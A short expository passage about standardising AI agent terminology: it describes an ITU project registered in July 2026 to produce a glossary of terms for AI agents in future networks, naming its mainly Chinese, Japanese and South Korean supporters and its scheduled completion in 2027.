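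Neutral wording is less useful to engineers whose products have to work together. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, found that several of its projects were using inconsistent terms for AI agents. In July 2026 it registered *Terms and definitions related to AI agents in future networks* (2026), a project to write a glossary that its later documents on agents can cite. Four of the project's six supporters are Chinese, including the network operators China Telecom and China Unicom, one is Japanese and one is South Korean. The ITU has scheduled the glossary for the third quarter of 2027. It will cover only agents in networks, so its definition may differ from ISO/IEC's.
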